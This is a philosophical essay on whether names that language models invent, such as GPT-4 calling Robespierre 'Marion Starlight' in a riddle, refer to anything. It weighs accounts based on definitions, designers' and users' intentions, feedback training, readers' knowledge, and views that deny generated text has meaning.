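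That gives bibliotechnists a good way to describe familiar names. But a consumer can take over a name only if it already has a meaning in the language, and "Marion Starlight" had none when it first appeared. Kaplan himself distinguished using words from creating them, and remarked that in our culture the people who create them are mostly parents, scientists and certain headline writers. To extend the consumerist account to new names, one would have to show that a language includes ways of making names as well as names.

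Stone and Stojnić propose a similar view, on which speakers coin words through conventional operations. The mind's language system carries out these operations mechanically when someone makes a suitable move in a conversation. "Let's call him N" is an obvious candidate for such a move. English has no convention about the name "Marion Starlight", but it has conventions about what follows when a text defines a name.

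### Names issued by programs

Simple programs often produce new names. An astronomical survey might name each star by its position, so that a star at right ascension 6 hours 45 minutes and declination −16° 42′ becomes J0645−1642. A program can generate such names for hundreds of millions of stars, most of which nobody has thought about individually. These names refer to the stars even though the program has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

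Nobody intended this particular name for this particular star, so the premise is false if it requires that. What the astronomers adopted was a general rule. If N(x) is the name that the program computes from the position of x, the rule is:

for every object x in the survey, N(x) stands for x.

This resembles the introduction of "Julius", except that a single decision covers every star in the catalogue. A weaker version of the premise can still hold. It requires only that somebody adopted a rule that determines what the name refers to, perhaps years before the program produced the name.

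Account names work in much the same way. If a website issues "user48213" to a new customer, the name stands for her account because the database links the two and people have agreed to treat such labels as names of accounts. A naming rule can even cover things that do not exist yet. The World Meteorological Organization keeps lists of names for future Atlantic storms, and forecasters give the next name to each new storm that becomes strong enough.

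Stone and Stojnić describe a related case, a bank's form letter in which "you" refers to whichever customer receives it, although its designers have never met her. They contrast form letters with chatbots. The designers of a form letter decide what information it will express and how, but nobody designed the content of a chatbot's reply in that way. The makers of GPT-4 may have had general intentions about its output, but they did not write a rule that pairs invented names with historical figures.

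Perhaps a rule does not have to begin with a decision. Grindrod reports the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to features of the nectar's location. The correspondence covers new places, so a bee can dance for a flower bed that no earlier dance indicated. On Millikan's theory, the dances represent things because such dances proved useful in the past, and nobody had to decide on the correspondence. The analogy is loose, since a dance is not a name and some theories ascribe attitudes to bees. But it suggests that a new sign can stand for a new thing by belonging to an existing system of signs.

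People have conventions for invented names, but such a convention could cover "Marion Starlight" only if something determines what the name refers to. Josef Breuer wrote about a patient as "Anna O.", and readers of a case history understand that such a name stands for the patient described. Breuer's knowledge of whom he had treated determined which patient that was. In the star catalogue, a recorded position determines which star a name refers to.

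A simple riddle program shows what GPT-4 would need to introduce a name. Suppose the program has a table of 500 historical figures with a few facts about each. It picks a row at random, takes an invented name from a list, and prints the facts under that name. If it picks Robespierre's row and prints "Marion Starlight sat on the Committee of Public Safety", the name plausibly stands for Robespierre. It would do so even if a fact in his row were false, because the row determines whom the riddle is about. The program has no beliefs, desires or intentions, although the person who wrote it presumably had some.

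A model that first writes "Robespierre" in its reasoning trace resembles this program, because the written name works like the selected row. A model that builds the description clue by clue has no equivalent of that row. The convention for invented names still applies to its text, but only the fit of the clues determines the bearer.

### A name defined in inherited words

Bibliotechnists could use the trace to give a more direct reply. In the training text, "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to Robespierre, but "Robespierre" does, many times. Suppose a model writes "Let 'Marion Starlight' stand for Robespierre" and then uses the new name. The defining sentence may be new, but on Lederman and Mahowald's own account it can have derivative meaning, just as "Plato was born in 1564" can. That sentence only mentions the new name, in quotation marks, so the name doesn't need a bearer yet.

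The argument has three premises. (1) The defining sentence has derivative meaning. (2) It assigns "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre. (3) Later inscriptions of the name in the same text refer to whoever the definition assigns it to. If all three are true, the name refers to Robespierre, and its reference comes indirectly, through the definition, from people who wrote about him under his own name.

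The third premise is the most doubtful. A sentence can mean that something is to have a name without giving it that name. If an actor playing a priest says "I name this child Ada", the baby he is holding does not become Ada, and a photocopy of a speech from a launching ceremony does not name a ship. Someone who thinks naming is an act will say the model's sentence likewise describes a naming that nobody has carried out.

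Definitions inside a text seem to work differently from ceremonies. Suppose a mathematics book says "Let n be the number of primes below 100" and then "n is odd". There are 25 such primes, so the second sentence is true. If the printer drops a zero from the definition, n becomes the number of primes below 10, which is 4, and the second sentence is false, even though the author intended n to be 25. Readers can correct the misprint if they notice it, but by convention the printed definition governs what follows.

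A language model could inherit this convention along with the words. Its training text contains many passages in which writers define a name or symbol and then use it as defined. If those writers had usually ignored their own definitions, a model trained on their text would presumably do the same. So models seem to pass Lederman and Mahowald's rough test for causal sensitivity to whether writers follow their definitions. When a model's later sentences follow its definition, the match is not a coincidence, though it would be if wind had written both in sand.

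Inherited reference can also survive a change of name. Suppose a court's software automatically replaces a defendant's name with "K." throughout a judgment. The judgment is still about her, because each "K." stands where her name stood. Even if a software fault caused the replacement, it would be strange to conclude that the judgment was no longer about anyone. Bibliotechnists can say that a definition similarly connects "Robespierre" and "Marion Starlight". An intentionalist can answer that the court had a policy of replacing names, or that readers supply one when they work out what happened. Even so, whenever the definition is written down, bibliotechnists have an alternative to attributing an intention to the model.

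It is harder to apply to the published example, where GPT-4 gave no definition and the prompt told it never to reveal the person's identity. A person wrote the prompt, so its words have basic meaning, and in effect they define the invented name as standing for the figure the model picks. If GPT-4 did pick Robespierre, even without having attitudes, its pick might complete this definition, as a selected row does in the riddle program. If it didn't, no figure satisfies the description "the one the model picked".

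Bibliotechnists could say that the clues define "Marion Starlight" as whoever fits all of them. But then the clues could not also be ordinary claims about that person, so GPT-4 could not have been mistaken about the pamphlet. Such a mistake would be possible if the name stood for whoever fits *most* of the clues, but nothing in GPT-4's text seems to be a reason to prefer that rule to the stricter one.

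The picture example raises a different difficulty, because the tower has no older name that could be used to define the new one. A model can still write "Let 'Ombrel' stand for the left tower in the picture above". The words of this description have derivative meanings, but they can pick out something new, as "the planet that disturbs Uranus" did. A philosopher who thinks that words like "above" need a speaker's intention to refer will object, but the picture's position in the text seems enough to settle the reference here, since there is only one picture above the sentence. If the model instead writes "Ombrel" beside the tower, the convention for labels on maps and diagrams may be enough to introduce the name without a definition.

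The reply is least convincing when a model starts using "Ombrel" without a definition or label. If it writes that Ombrel has three windows and stands to the left of the bridge, a reader can work out which tower fits. But as with Robespierre and the clues, a tower can fit the description without being what the name stands for. Bibliotechnists then have to find a human intention that connects the name to the tower, or deny that the name refers.

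## Borrowing an intention from the people around the model

When a model uses a new name without defining it, somebody's intention might still determine what the name stands for. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who could have a suitable intention: those who rate the model's outputs during training, its designers, those who write its prompts, and its readers. They find a problem with each group, though they think readers are the bibliotechnist's best option.

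Nobody in these groups needs to have thought of the name "Marion Starlight", or even of Robespierre. Astronomers who adopt a naming rule for a catalogue never think about most of the stars in it. A general intention could work the same way, as long as something connects it to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just.

### Feedback as a standard of truth

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model trained only on text is stuck in the same way. They argue that at least some models are not, mainly because of human feedback.

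The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a system's internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who interact with the world wrote the training text.

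The second condition uses a notion of function from biology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump because that is what helped animals with hearts survive. A thing can succeed or fail at its function. If natural selection favoured certain neurons because they detect edges, one that fires when there is no edge is firing in error.

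Training is a kind of selection too, but predicting the next token seems to set a standard that concerns only text, because a model can predict a false sentence perfectly. Feedback can add a different standard, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified example, where judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Internal states survive training on these preferences because they carry information about the world. They can fail to do this at times, just as a heart can fail to pump, so a model that sometimes makes things up may still have states that are about the world.

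At least in the later versions of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, raters matter because their preferences select some of a model's internal states over others. No rater has to intend any word to refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald therefore don't quite capture the view when they describe it as the idea that human intentions ground a model's reference by aligning it with human goals. Bibliotechnists can accept the view, since Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language or have mental states.

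It is less clear that feedback can give a *new* name its bearer. Raters may have seen other riddles with invented names and preferred those whose clues were true. But a rater can't judge whether "Marion Starlight sat on the Committee of Public Safety" is true until she has decided who Marion Starlight is, so a preference for true clues can't be what gives the name its bearer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another route, in which a model's output is connected to a thing if an internal state about that thing helps to cause the output. GPT-4 may well have had a state about Robespierre when it wrote its description. But that state would also have helped to produce the word "pamphlet", which doesn't name him. Feedback might therefore explain why the description as a whole is about Robespierre without explaining why one new expression in it is his name.

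Lederman and Mahowald object on different grounds. They point out that models without feedback training also produce text that seems meaningful, and conjecture that such models could perform the naming tasks well enough to give us equal reason to think their names refer. The conjecture is plausible, but testing it would take some care because a model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. An experimenter might have to present the task as an unfinished book of riddles with a few solved examples.

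Even if the conjecture is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that prediction alone can sometimes supply the right kind of function. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found patterns inside the model that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model had come to track the board because that helped it predict the next move.

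In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they offer this argument "more tentatively" than the one from feedback, though *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that their first version already allowed grounding without feedback in limited domains. Othello is a limited domain, with a small board and strict rules, but it is hard to say whether the lives of French revolutionaries form one too. The picture example looks more promising, because a picture made of keyboard characters has a definite layout, and tracking that layout would help a model predict the description that follows.

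*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, raises a further objection. It argues that feedback directs a model's internal states towards human beliefs rather than the world. If every rater wrongly believed that Robespierre wrote a famous pamphlet against the monarchy, they would reward a model for saying so. This may be a serious problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, but it hardly matters for coined names. The raters' false belief would still be about Robespierre, and bibliotechnists already think that models pass on what people believe.

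### What the designers wanted

A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, such as 21.38407 degrees, and the number still stands for that temperature. Lederman and Mahowald suggest this is because the maker had a general intention that any number it displayed would stand for the corresponding temperature. The makers of a language model might similarly have intended its words, including any names it invents, to mean something in English.

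Wheeler develops an account of this kind in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, where they receive automatic messages from Bank of America addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. When Wheeler filled in the bank's form, he used "Samuel" for himself, and the bank's computer then generated the messages to him. Wheeler attributes the reference to a standing intention that the bank and its customers share.

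ChatGPT has no form that links its names to people, so Wheeler appeals to a more general purpose. Its designers built it to produce true sentences that answer people's queries, and he argues that its sentences can therefore be true or false. His thermostat can likewise display a true sentence about the temperature, though it has no intentions. Wheeler puts this in terms of Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do. On Millikan's theory, things can have proper functions without a designer, because of what earlier things of the same kind did. Wheeler says that language models did have designers, who succeeded in doing what they intended.

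Wheeler doesn't discuss coined names, but his account may suit them better than Koch's because it doesn't need a chain of earlier uses. He thinks ChatGPT treats a name as something like a detailed description. This resembles John Searle's 1958 theory that a name stands for whoever fits enough of the descriptions people associate with it, with some descriptions perhaps counting more than others. If GPT-4's designers built it to produce truths, we have a reason to take "Marion Starlight" as a name for the person most of the clues are true of. The name could then refer to Robespierre despite the clue about the pamphlet.

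But this gives the wrong result when a model is badly mistaken. Suppose a model writes "Robespierre" in its reasoning trace, gives him an invented name and then gets so much wrong that its clues fit Sieyès better. Surely it has still described Robespierre, only badly. A faulty thermometer doesn't raise this difficulty, because its location determines which room it measures. If it displays 30 degrees in a room at 20, its report about that room is false. Given the designers' purpose, the model's output should be true, but something else has to determine whom it should be true of.

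Lederman and Mahowald object that people can build the same model for different reasons. For example, Team A might want to measure how probable various sentences are, for use in some other program, while Team B wants a chatbot. If meaning came from the designers' intentions, only Team B's model would produce meaningful text in the naming tasks, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

On Lederman and Mahowald's own account of ordinary sentences, the familiar words in both models' outputs inherit their meaning from the training text, whatever either team wanted. A bibliotechnist therefore need not accept the odd conclusion that all of Team A's text is meaningless. The designers' intentions would matter only for the new names. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre in Team B's output and perhaps to nobody in Team A's, in sentences that are otherwise alike. This result is still surprising,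 but it is much less of a problem for bibliotechnism.

People can also give a tool a purpose its makers did not have in mind, just as a brick becomes a doorstop when someone uses it as one. A model that only measures probabilities does not write anything until someone samples text from it. If Team A's engineers did that to get riddles, they would be using their model as a chatbot, and their present purpose seems to matter more than their original one. The case is difficult only if someone samples the text for a purpose unrelated to its meaning, such as testing a printer.

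### What the user asked for

The person who writes the prompt can more easily intend something about the new name, because she has asked for one. A boat owner who tells a chatbot to name her boat can decide in advance to accept whatever it suggests. If it replies "Sea Wren", her decision makes that the boat's name, even though the program supplied it.

The user in Lederman and Mahowald's example knows neither the name nor the person in advance, so her intention has to leave both open. On their account, she intends whatever name the model produces to refer to the person the surrounding text best describes. The resulting name resembles "Julius", the name for whoever invented the zip, except that the model supplies both the name and the description.

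This intention would be enough to give the name a referent, but probably few users have it. The prompt asks the model to pick a person, so a user would naturally intend the name to stand for the person the model picks. If GPT-4 never picked anyone, that intention gives the name no referent. The user could instead intend it to stand for whoever best fits the clues, but she probably hasn't considered the matter. A suitable intention is easier to form with the picture prompt. A user who asks a model to name the parts of a drawing can intend each name to stand for the part the model labels with it, and the drawing shows which part that is.

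To test whether the user matters, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a process that feeds random prompts to a model, perhaps from a unigram model, which picks words without regard to context. By chance, the process produces their prompt, and the model replies with the text about Marion Starlight. They judge that the name would still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything.

A random prompt has no user behind it, and on Lederman and Mahowald's own account it has no meaning either, because a sentence that a unigram model produces by a fluke is meaningless even if it looks like a perfectly good request. The prompt therefore doesn't ask anyone to pick a historical figure, and it doesn't define the invented name as standing for that figure. This means bibliotechnists can't get the name's reference from a definition in the prompt, and they could reasonably conclude that in this case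 the name refers to nobody.

Someone who finds this conclusion implausible may be thinking of what a person would do. If a woman found the same words written in the sand by the wind and decided to play along, the name she invented would refer to Robespierre because she had decided to use it for him. If we imagine the model in her place, we naturally judge that its name refers too. But bibliotechnists may fairly refuse to rely on that judgement, because whether the model can decide anything is the question in dispute.

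### What a reader could learn

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give readers a central part in determining what a text means. According to Lederman and Mahowald's summary, Cappelen and Dever hold that the meaning of generated text depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. They call the proposal a "metametasemantics". Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings, and a metametasemantics is an account of how to choose between the possible answers. They propose choosing the interpretation that gives the interpreter the most knowledge.

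On this view, no reader has to form an intention about "Marion Starlight", and perhaps nobody has to read the text at all. It is enough that someone could learn more from the text by taking the name to stand for Robespierre than for anyone else. A reader who took it to stand for Sieyès would falsely believe that Sieyès died in Thermidor. The proposal also doesn't depend on what the designers wanted or where the prompt came from, so Lederman and Mahowald's cases of the two teams and the random prompt do not affect it.

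However, a riddle may not teach its readers much. They can recognise Robespierre from the Committee of Public Safety and the execution only if they already know those facts about him. But if GPT-4 had added that Marion Starlight lodged with a carpenter's family, a reader who had recognised Robespierre could have learned something new about him, provided the model was reliable enough to learn from.

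Lederman and Mahowald mainly worry that an approach based on readers would count too many things as meaningful. They imagine an admirer of Shakespeare who writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand, and wind that happens to leave the same marks. Only the admirer's marks have meaning, but a simple theory on which marks mean whatever readers take them to mean can't distinguish the two, because readers would interpret both the same way.

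Cappelen and Dever can presumably distinguish them. Anyone who believed what the wind had written would be right only by luck, since the wind could just as easily have left "1654", and a lucky true belief is not knowledge. So Lederman and Mahowald construct a case without luck, in which a species of frog evolves to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. A listener could use it to learn about tomorrow's weather. Cappelen and Dever would then seem committed to saying the croak has linguistic meaning, which it intuitively does not.

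The frog's croak is better described as a sign of rain in the way that smoke is a sign of fire. Its resemblance to the English word is a coincidence, and the frog would have croaked the same way if English had never existed. A language model's words resemble English words because the model learned from English text. This difference suggests an amendment that draws on Lederman and Mahowald's own account of ordinary sentences. What a reader could learn from a text would determine what a new name refers to only if the text depends causally on whether what people have written is intelligible. The wind and the frog don't meet this condition, but language models plausibly do.

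The amended view would also have to give priority to a name's history. When a model wrongly says that Danton died the day after his arrest in Thermidor, readers could learn more by taking "Danton" to stand for Robespierre, but the sentence is still a false claim about Danton. Bibliotechnists can deal with this by letting familiar names keep their inherited reference and applying the test of knowledge only to names without one. This would answer the challenge that Lederman and Mahowald pose for readers, which is to exclude the wind without excluding language models. Bibliotechnists would still have to explain why a possible gain in knowledge should attach a name to a person. A reader of *Primary Colors* might learn a good deal about Clinton by taking "Jack Stanton" to stand for him, but "Jack Stanton" still doesn't seem to be Clinton's name.

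### Taking the people away

Lederman and Mahowald test each proposal by removing someone from the case. They remove the user, the raters and the designers who wanted a chatbot, and judge that the name would still refer. To test whether readers could supply the intention, they remove the human writer instead, and judge that the marks or sounds have no meaning even though someone could interpret them.

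Removing the user can show at most that the name can refer without her intention. Her intention may still contribute when she is there. If someone unplugs a laptop and the screen stays lit, the battery must be powering it now, but the mains may have been powering it before. In the random-prompt case, the designers still have their purposes and readers can still learn from the text. In the two-team case, Team A's model may still have a user who wants an invented name.

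Lederman and Mahowald criticise the appeal to designers as not general enough, because they want an explanation that covers every relevant model. But names already get their bearers in different ways, as the names of children and storms do. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related suggestion about systems that combine a language model with memory, tools and other parts, which is that different parts may acquire their content through different histories and roles. A bibliotechnist could similarly say that the user's intention determines what a new name refers to in one conversation and the designers' purpose determines it in another.

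This flexibility means that the sources can conflict. Suppose a user privately intends the invented name to stand for the youngest member of the Committee of Public Safety, who was Saint-Just, but the finished text fits Robespierre better and every reader takes it to be about him. A bibliotechnist has to say which source prevails, and why. Otherwise, it would be too easy to pick whichever source gives the desired answer in each case.

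Almost everyone will agree that wind can't write about Shakespeare, but the verdict on the two teams is much less secure. In the sand case, Lederman and Mahowald accept that two inscriptions can look identical yet differ in meaning because of how they came about. So they can't reject the appeal to designers merely because it treats identical texts differently. They have to argue that a difference in the designers' purposes is the wrong kind of difference to change what a text means.

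Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such distinctions. In a case they call Lucky Pre-Training, one model receives feedback, while another is trained only to predict text and ends up with the same weights by coincidence. They hold that if some internal states are about the world only because of the feedback, those states are about the world in the first model but not in the second, even though the two models would behave identically. Lederman and Mahowald would presumably find this as odd as the case of the two teams. Neither reaction is neutral evidence, because each fits the theory that side already favours.

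Philosophers have had a similar dispute about Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living person that lightning creates by accident. *What really lives in the swamp?* defends such outlandish cases against Millikan and others, but only as illustrations of how scientists reason, not as examples of the kinds of things they study. A similar view seems right for the random prompt. The prompt is a good way to find out what a theory of names commits us to, but we can't tell that the imagined name refers just by inspecting it.

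Wheeler agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the text of an accidental duplicate of a language model would have no meaning of its own. But such a duplicate has no connection to human writing either, so this does not settle the dispute about coined names. A better test would keep the training text and remove all four groups of people at once. Suppose a fault in an abandoned data centre starts a program that trains a model on an archive of human writing. Nobody wanted the model, nobody rates its outputs, and a random string of words prompts it to write about Marion Starlight in a file that nobody will open. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the familiar words in the file have meanings, just as the words on an accidental photocopy do. If "Marion Starlight" also refers to Robespierre there, none of the four groups is needed, except perhaps readers who could have opened the file. But this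 is the case where we can be least confident that the name refers to anyone.

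## Denying that the new names mean anything

Bibliotechnists who cannot find a human intention behind "Marion Starlight" can deny that the name refers to Robespierre. There would then be no reference for an intention to explain. Some philosophers go further and deny that any text from a language model has meaning. A bibliotechnist can instead accept that ordinary generated sentences inherit their meaning from human writing and deny only that coined names refer. The broader denial has received far more discussion, and some of the ideas behind it are useful for the narrower one.

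### Learning from form alone

The recent debate began with *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions, the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker uses the expression e to convey the intention i. Training on text alone supplies the expressions without the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained this way can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

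They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. This works for small talk. Then the speaker receiving its replies writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have no useful advice to give.

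A current chatbot would probably do better, because its training text contains plenty about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main argument, which is about what the octopus could learn, not how well it could pass for a person. But showing that the resulting text is meaningless takes a further premise, that a text has a meaning only if whatever produced it has learned what it means. Lederman and Mahowald call this a natural inference from Bender and Koller's discussion. It is doubtful, though, since a photocopier has learned nothing and its copies have a meaning.

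Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill give a different reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that meaning lies in the relations among concepts. Someone who understands what a postage stamp is, for instance, knows how stamps relate to letters, envelopes and payment, and a model can learn much about such relations from text.

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, "Marion Starlight" can have a meaning too, since GPT-4's text relates the name to the Revolution, the Committee of Public Safety and the Terror. But as their title suggests, a word can have this kind of meaning without referring to anything, and "Vulcan" is an example. Their reply therefore helps against the claim that the new names mean nothing, but someone who denies only that the names refer can accept it.

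### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the fullest recent case for the sweeping denial. They argue that an inscription has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have no attitudes of the right kind. They conclude that the models' output has no meaning.

The main support for the first premise comes from ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false. Her listeners' interpretation would make her sentence true, so her own intention must determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

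Other expressions work similarly. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. On this view, even words that seem unambiguous need an intention, because the same marks could belong to different languages. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car. But speakers can't mean whatever they like. In Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect anyone there to understand her.

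These cases show that intentions often settle which of several available meanings an expression has. The claim that an expression has no meaning without an intention goes further, and another of the bat examples fits awkwardly with it. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the original speaker's intention determines what her report means, even though she may not know its content. They explain this by saying that she defers to the speaker, which a language model can't do. But a bibliotechnist can reply that what matters is how her words depend on the speaker's, and that words can depend on earlier words in this way without anyone deferring.

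Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. Speakers don't have to think about conventions before they speak. An intention can be implicit, consisting of a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. For example, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and if the first leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

When the intentions are this modest, the argument depends largely on the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, and argue that nothing in its numbers indicates which kind of data it is processing. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street. But a model, they say, has only information about which tokens tend to occur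 together, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.

The training objective does not determine what a model's internal states are about, as Othello-GPT's internal record of the board suggests. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet people have beliefs about subway lines. It also matters little that one kind of network can process many kinds of data, since nerve cells use similar electrical signals for sounds and smells.

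This is a problem for bibliotechnists who want to use the argument. If an internal state about Robespierre led GPT-4 to write its clues, GPT-4 might count as having an implicit intention to write about him. The second premise would then be false, and so would the bibliotechnists' own claim that models have no attitudes. Anyone who accepts the first premise in this modest form is assuming that language models have no such states.

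### Replies and counter-replies

Externalists and internalists both try to explain meaning without intentions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name in a model's output can refer to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be the famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection is weaker if the surrounding text can settle which source matters, as it can with "Aristotle". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that causal relations are everywhere, and most effects do not represent their causes.

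Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Piantadosi and Hill by considering "and", the word that best suits an internalist. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true, and a model's use of "and" may well conform to this rule. But so may an electrical circuit in which a lamp lights only when two switches are on. The pattern gives "and" its ordinary meaning only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have already shown that a model's sentences can't be true or false. Their reply therefore depends on the rest of their argument. A bibliotechnist who thinks that the other words in a sentence have inherited their meanings can say the same about "and".

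More recent replies attack the first premise. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, starts from Paul Grice's analysis of what it is to mean something by an utterance. On this analysis, the speaker intends her audience to form a certain belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. Leighton objects that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such complicated intentions, yet people understand her. This is a good objection to making Grice's analysis a condition of all meaning, but it doesn't work against the modest version. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the child has an implicit intention, because wanting the cookie leads her to say "want".

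Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to have a meaning. That is true, but the doctor did write the message to communicate something. The case shows that a text can convey something its author never intended, but it does not settle whether a text can have a meaning when nobody intended anything by it.

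### How people could learn from meaningless text

If generated text has no meaning, it is puzzling that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give it an ersatz meaning by pretence, choosing the interpretation they can expect to gain most from. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies, "A bat is a mammal and can fly." On their view, "bat" in this reply does not refer to the animal. But the reply would be plainly false if it were about sports equipment, so the user takes it to be about the animal and ends up with a true belief. This can't be ordinary learning from testimony, because nobody has told the user anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how this process produces knowledge.

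Mallory (2023) had already worked out a more detailed answer of this kind in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. He holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Such games can teach people about the real world. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone by looking at the arch of the foot. The object need not have been made for this purpose. Kendall Walton, whose theory of make-believe Mallory applies, imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and thought people could enjoy it much as they enjoy other stories. In the same way, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou" can learn the capital without being confused about what Siri is.

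Fictionalism easily accounts for "Marion Starlight". On this view, users pretend that a speaker has thought of Robespierre, invented a name for him and made a mistake about a pamphlet, but nobody has actually named anyone. The main difficulty is that people who use a model to look up a capital city don't seem to be pretending anything. Mallory would presumably have to say that the pretence is too habitual for them to notice.

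Two shorter arguments have similar conclusions. Gary Ostertag's *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023) treats the content of generated text as an illusion, a meaning that readers merely grant it. Lisa Titus (2024) argues that a program can use statistics about which words occur together to produce text that seems meaningful, without understanding any of it. As with Bender and Koller's argument, it does not follow that the text is meaningless.

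Generated text might also have what Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Lederman and Mahowald mention this possibility and ask what the text would be a sign of and how the account would explain new names, but they leave both questions unanswered.

If a chatbot's sentence is a sign of something, as smoke is a sign of fire, a fact about human writing is a better candidate than the fact the sentence appears to state. Grice pointed out that spots mean measles in this sense only if the patient has measles, so if "Shakespeare was born in 2023" naturally meant that he was born in 2023, it would have to be true. When a chatbot gives Shakespeare's year of birth as 1564, this is a sign that many people have written that date, much as a thermometer reading is a sign of the temperature. Mallory also compares chatbots with scientific instruments. However, each output is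 partly random, so a single surprising sentence is as weak a sign as one reading from an erratic instrument.

It is harder to explain through natural meaning how a new name could refer to someone. Smoke means fire, but no part of the smoke is a name for the fire. Similarly, GPT-4's text may be a sign of what people have written about Robespierre, but that doesn't make "Marion Starlight" his name any more than it makes "paranoid" his name. Someone who relies on natural meaning will therefore have to deny that the new name refers.

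The sweeping denial also weakens the positive half of bibliotechnism. A library passes on knowledge because its books mean something. If nothing a language model produces has meaning, the comparison with libraries fails, leaving bibliotechnists with the comparison with instruments.

### Denying only the new names

A bibliotechnist can avoid these difficulties by accepting that ordinary output has derivative meaning and denying only that coined names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response, which keeps bibliotechnism fairly simple, and say it deserves more detailed consideration.

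Defenders of this view have to explain what the sentences about Marion Starlight amount to if the name stands for nobody. On a view usually traced to Frege, "Marion Starlight sat on the Committee of Public Safety" is neither true nor false. Other philosophers would call it false, because there is no such person. On both views, the sentence has the same truth status as "Marion Starlight walked on the moon", although the first is obviously a much better clue.

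Mathematics suggests a way to mark this difference. The formula "x is a prime number" isn't true or false until x has a value, but it is true *of* 29 and false of 28. If a puzzle adds that x lies between 24 and 30, the only solution is 29, although nobody has made "x" a name for that number. Bibliotechnists can treat "Marion Starlight" as a placeholder like x, and GPT-4's sentences as conditions

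C₁(x), C₂(x), …, Cₙ(x)

on whoever fills it. The phrase "the Committee of Public Safety" in these conditions refers in the ordinary, inherited way. To solve the riddle is to find the person of whom all the conditions, or as many as possible, are true.

A reader who has solved the riddle could still infer from a clue about a carpenter's family that Robespierre lodged with one, if she had good reason to think that all the clues fitted the same person. Her new belief would be about Robespierre under his own name, so it wouldn't require "Marion Starlight" to refer to him. The inference can go wrong, as it would with the clue about the pamphlet. On this view, that clue is a condition that Robespierre doesn't meet, rather than a false statement about him, and it makes the riddle a poor one. That seems right if GPT-4 never picked him.

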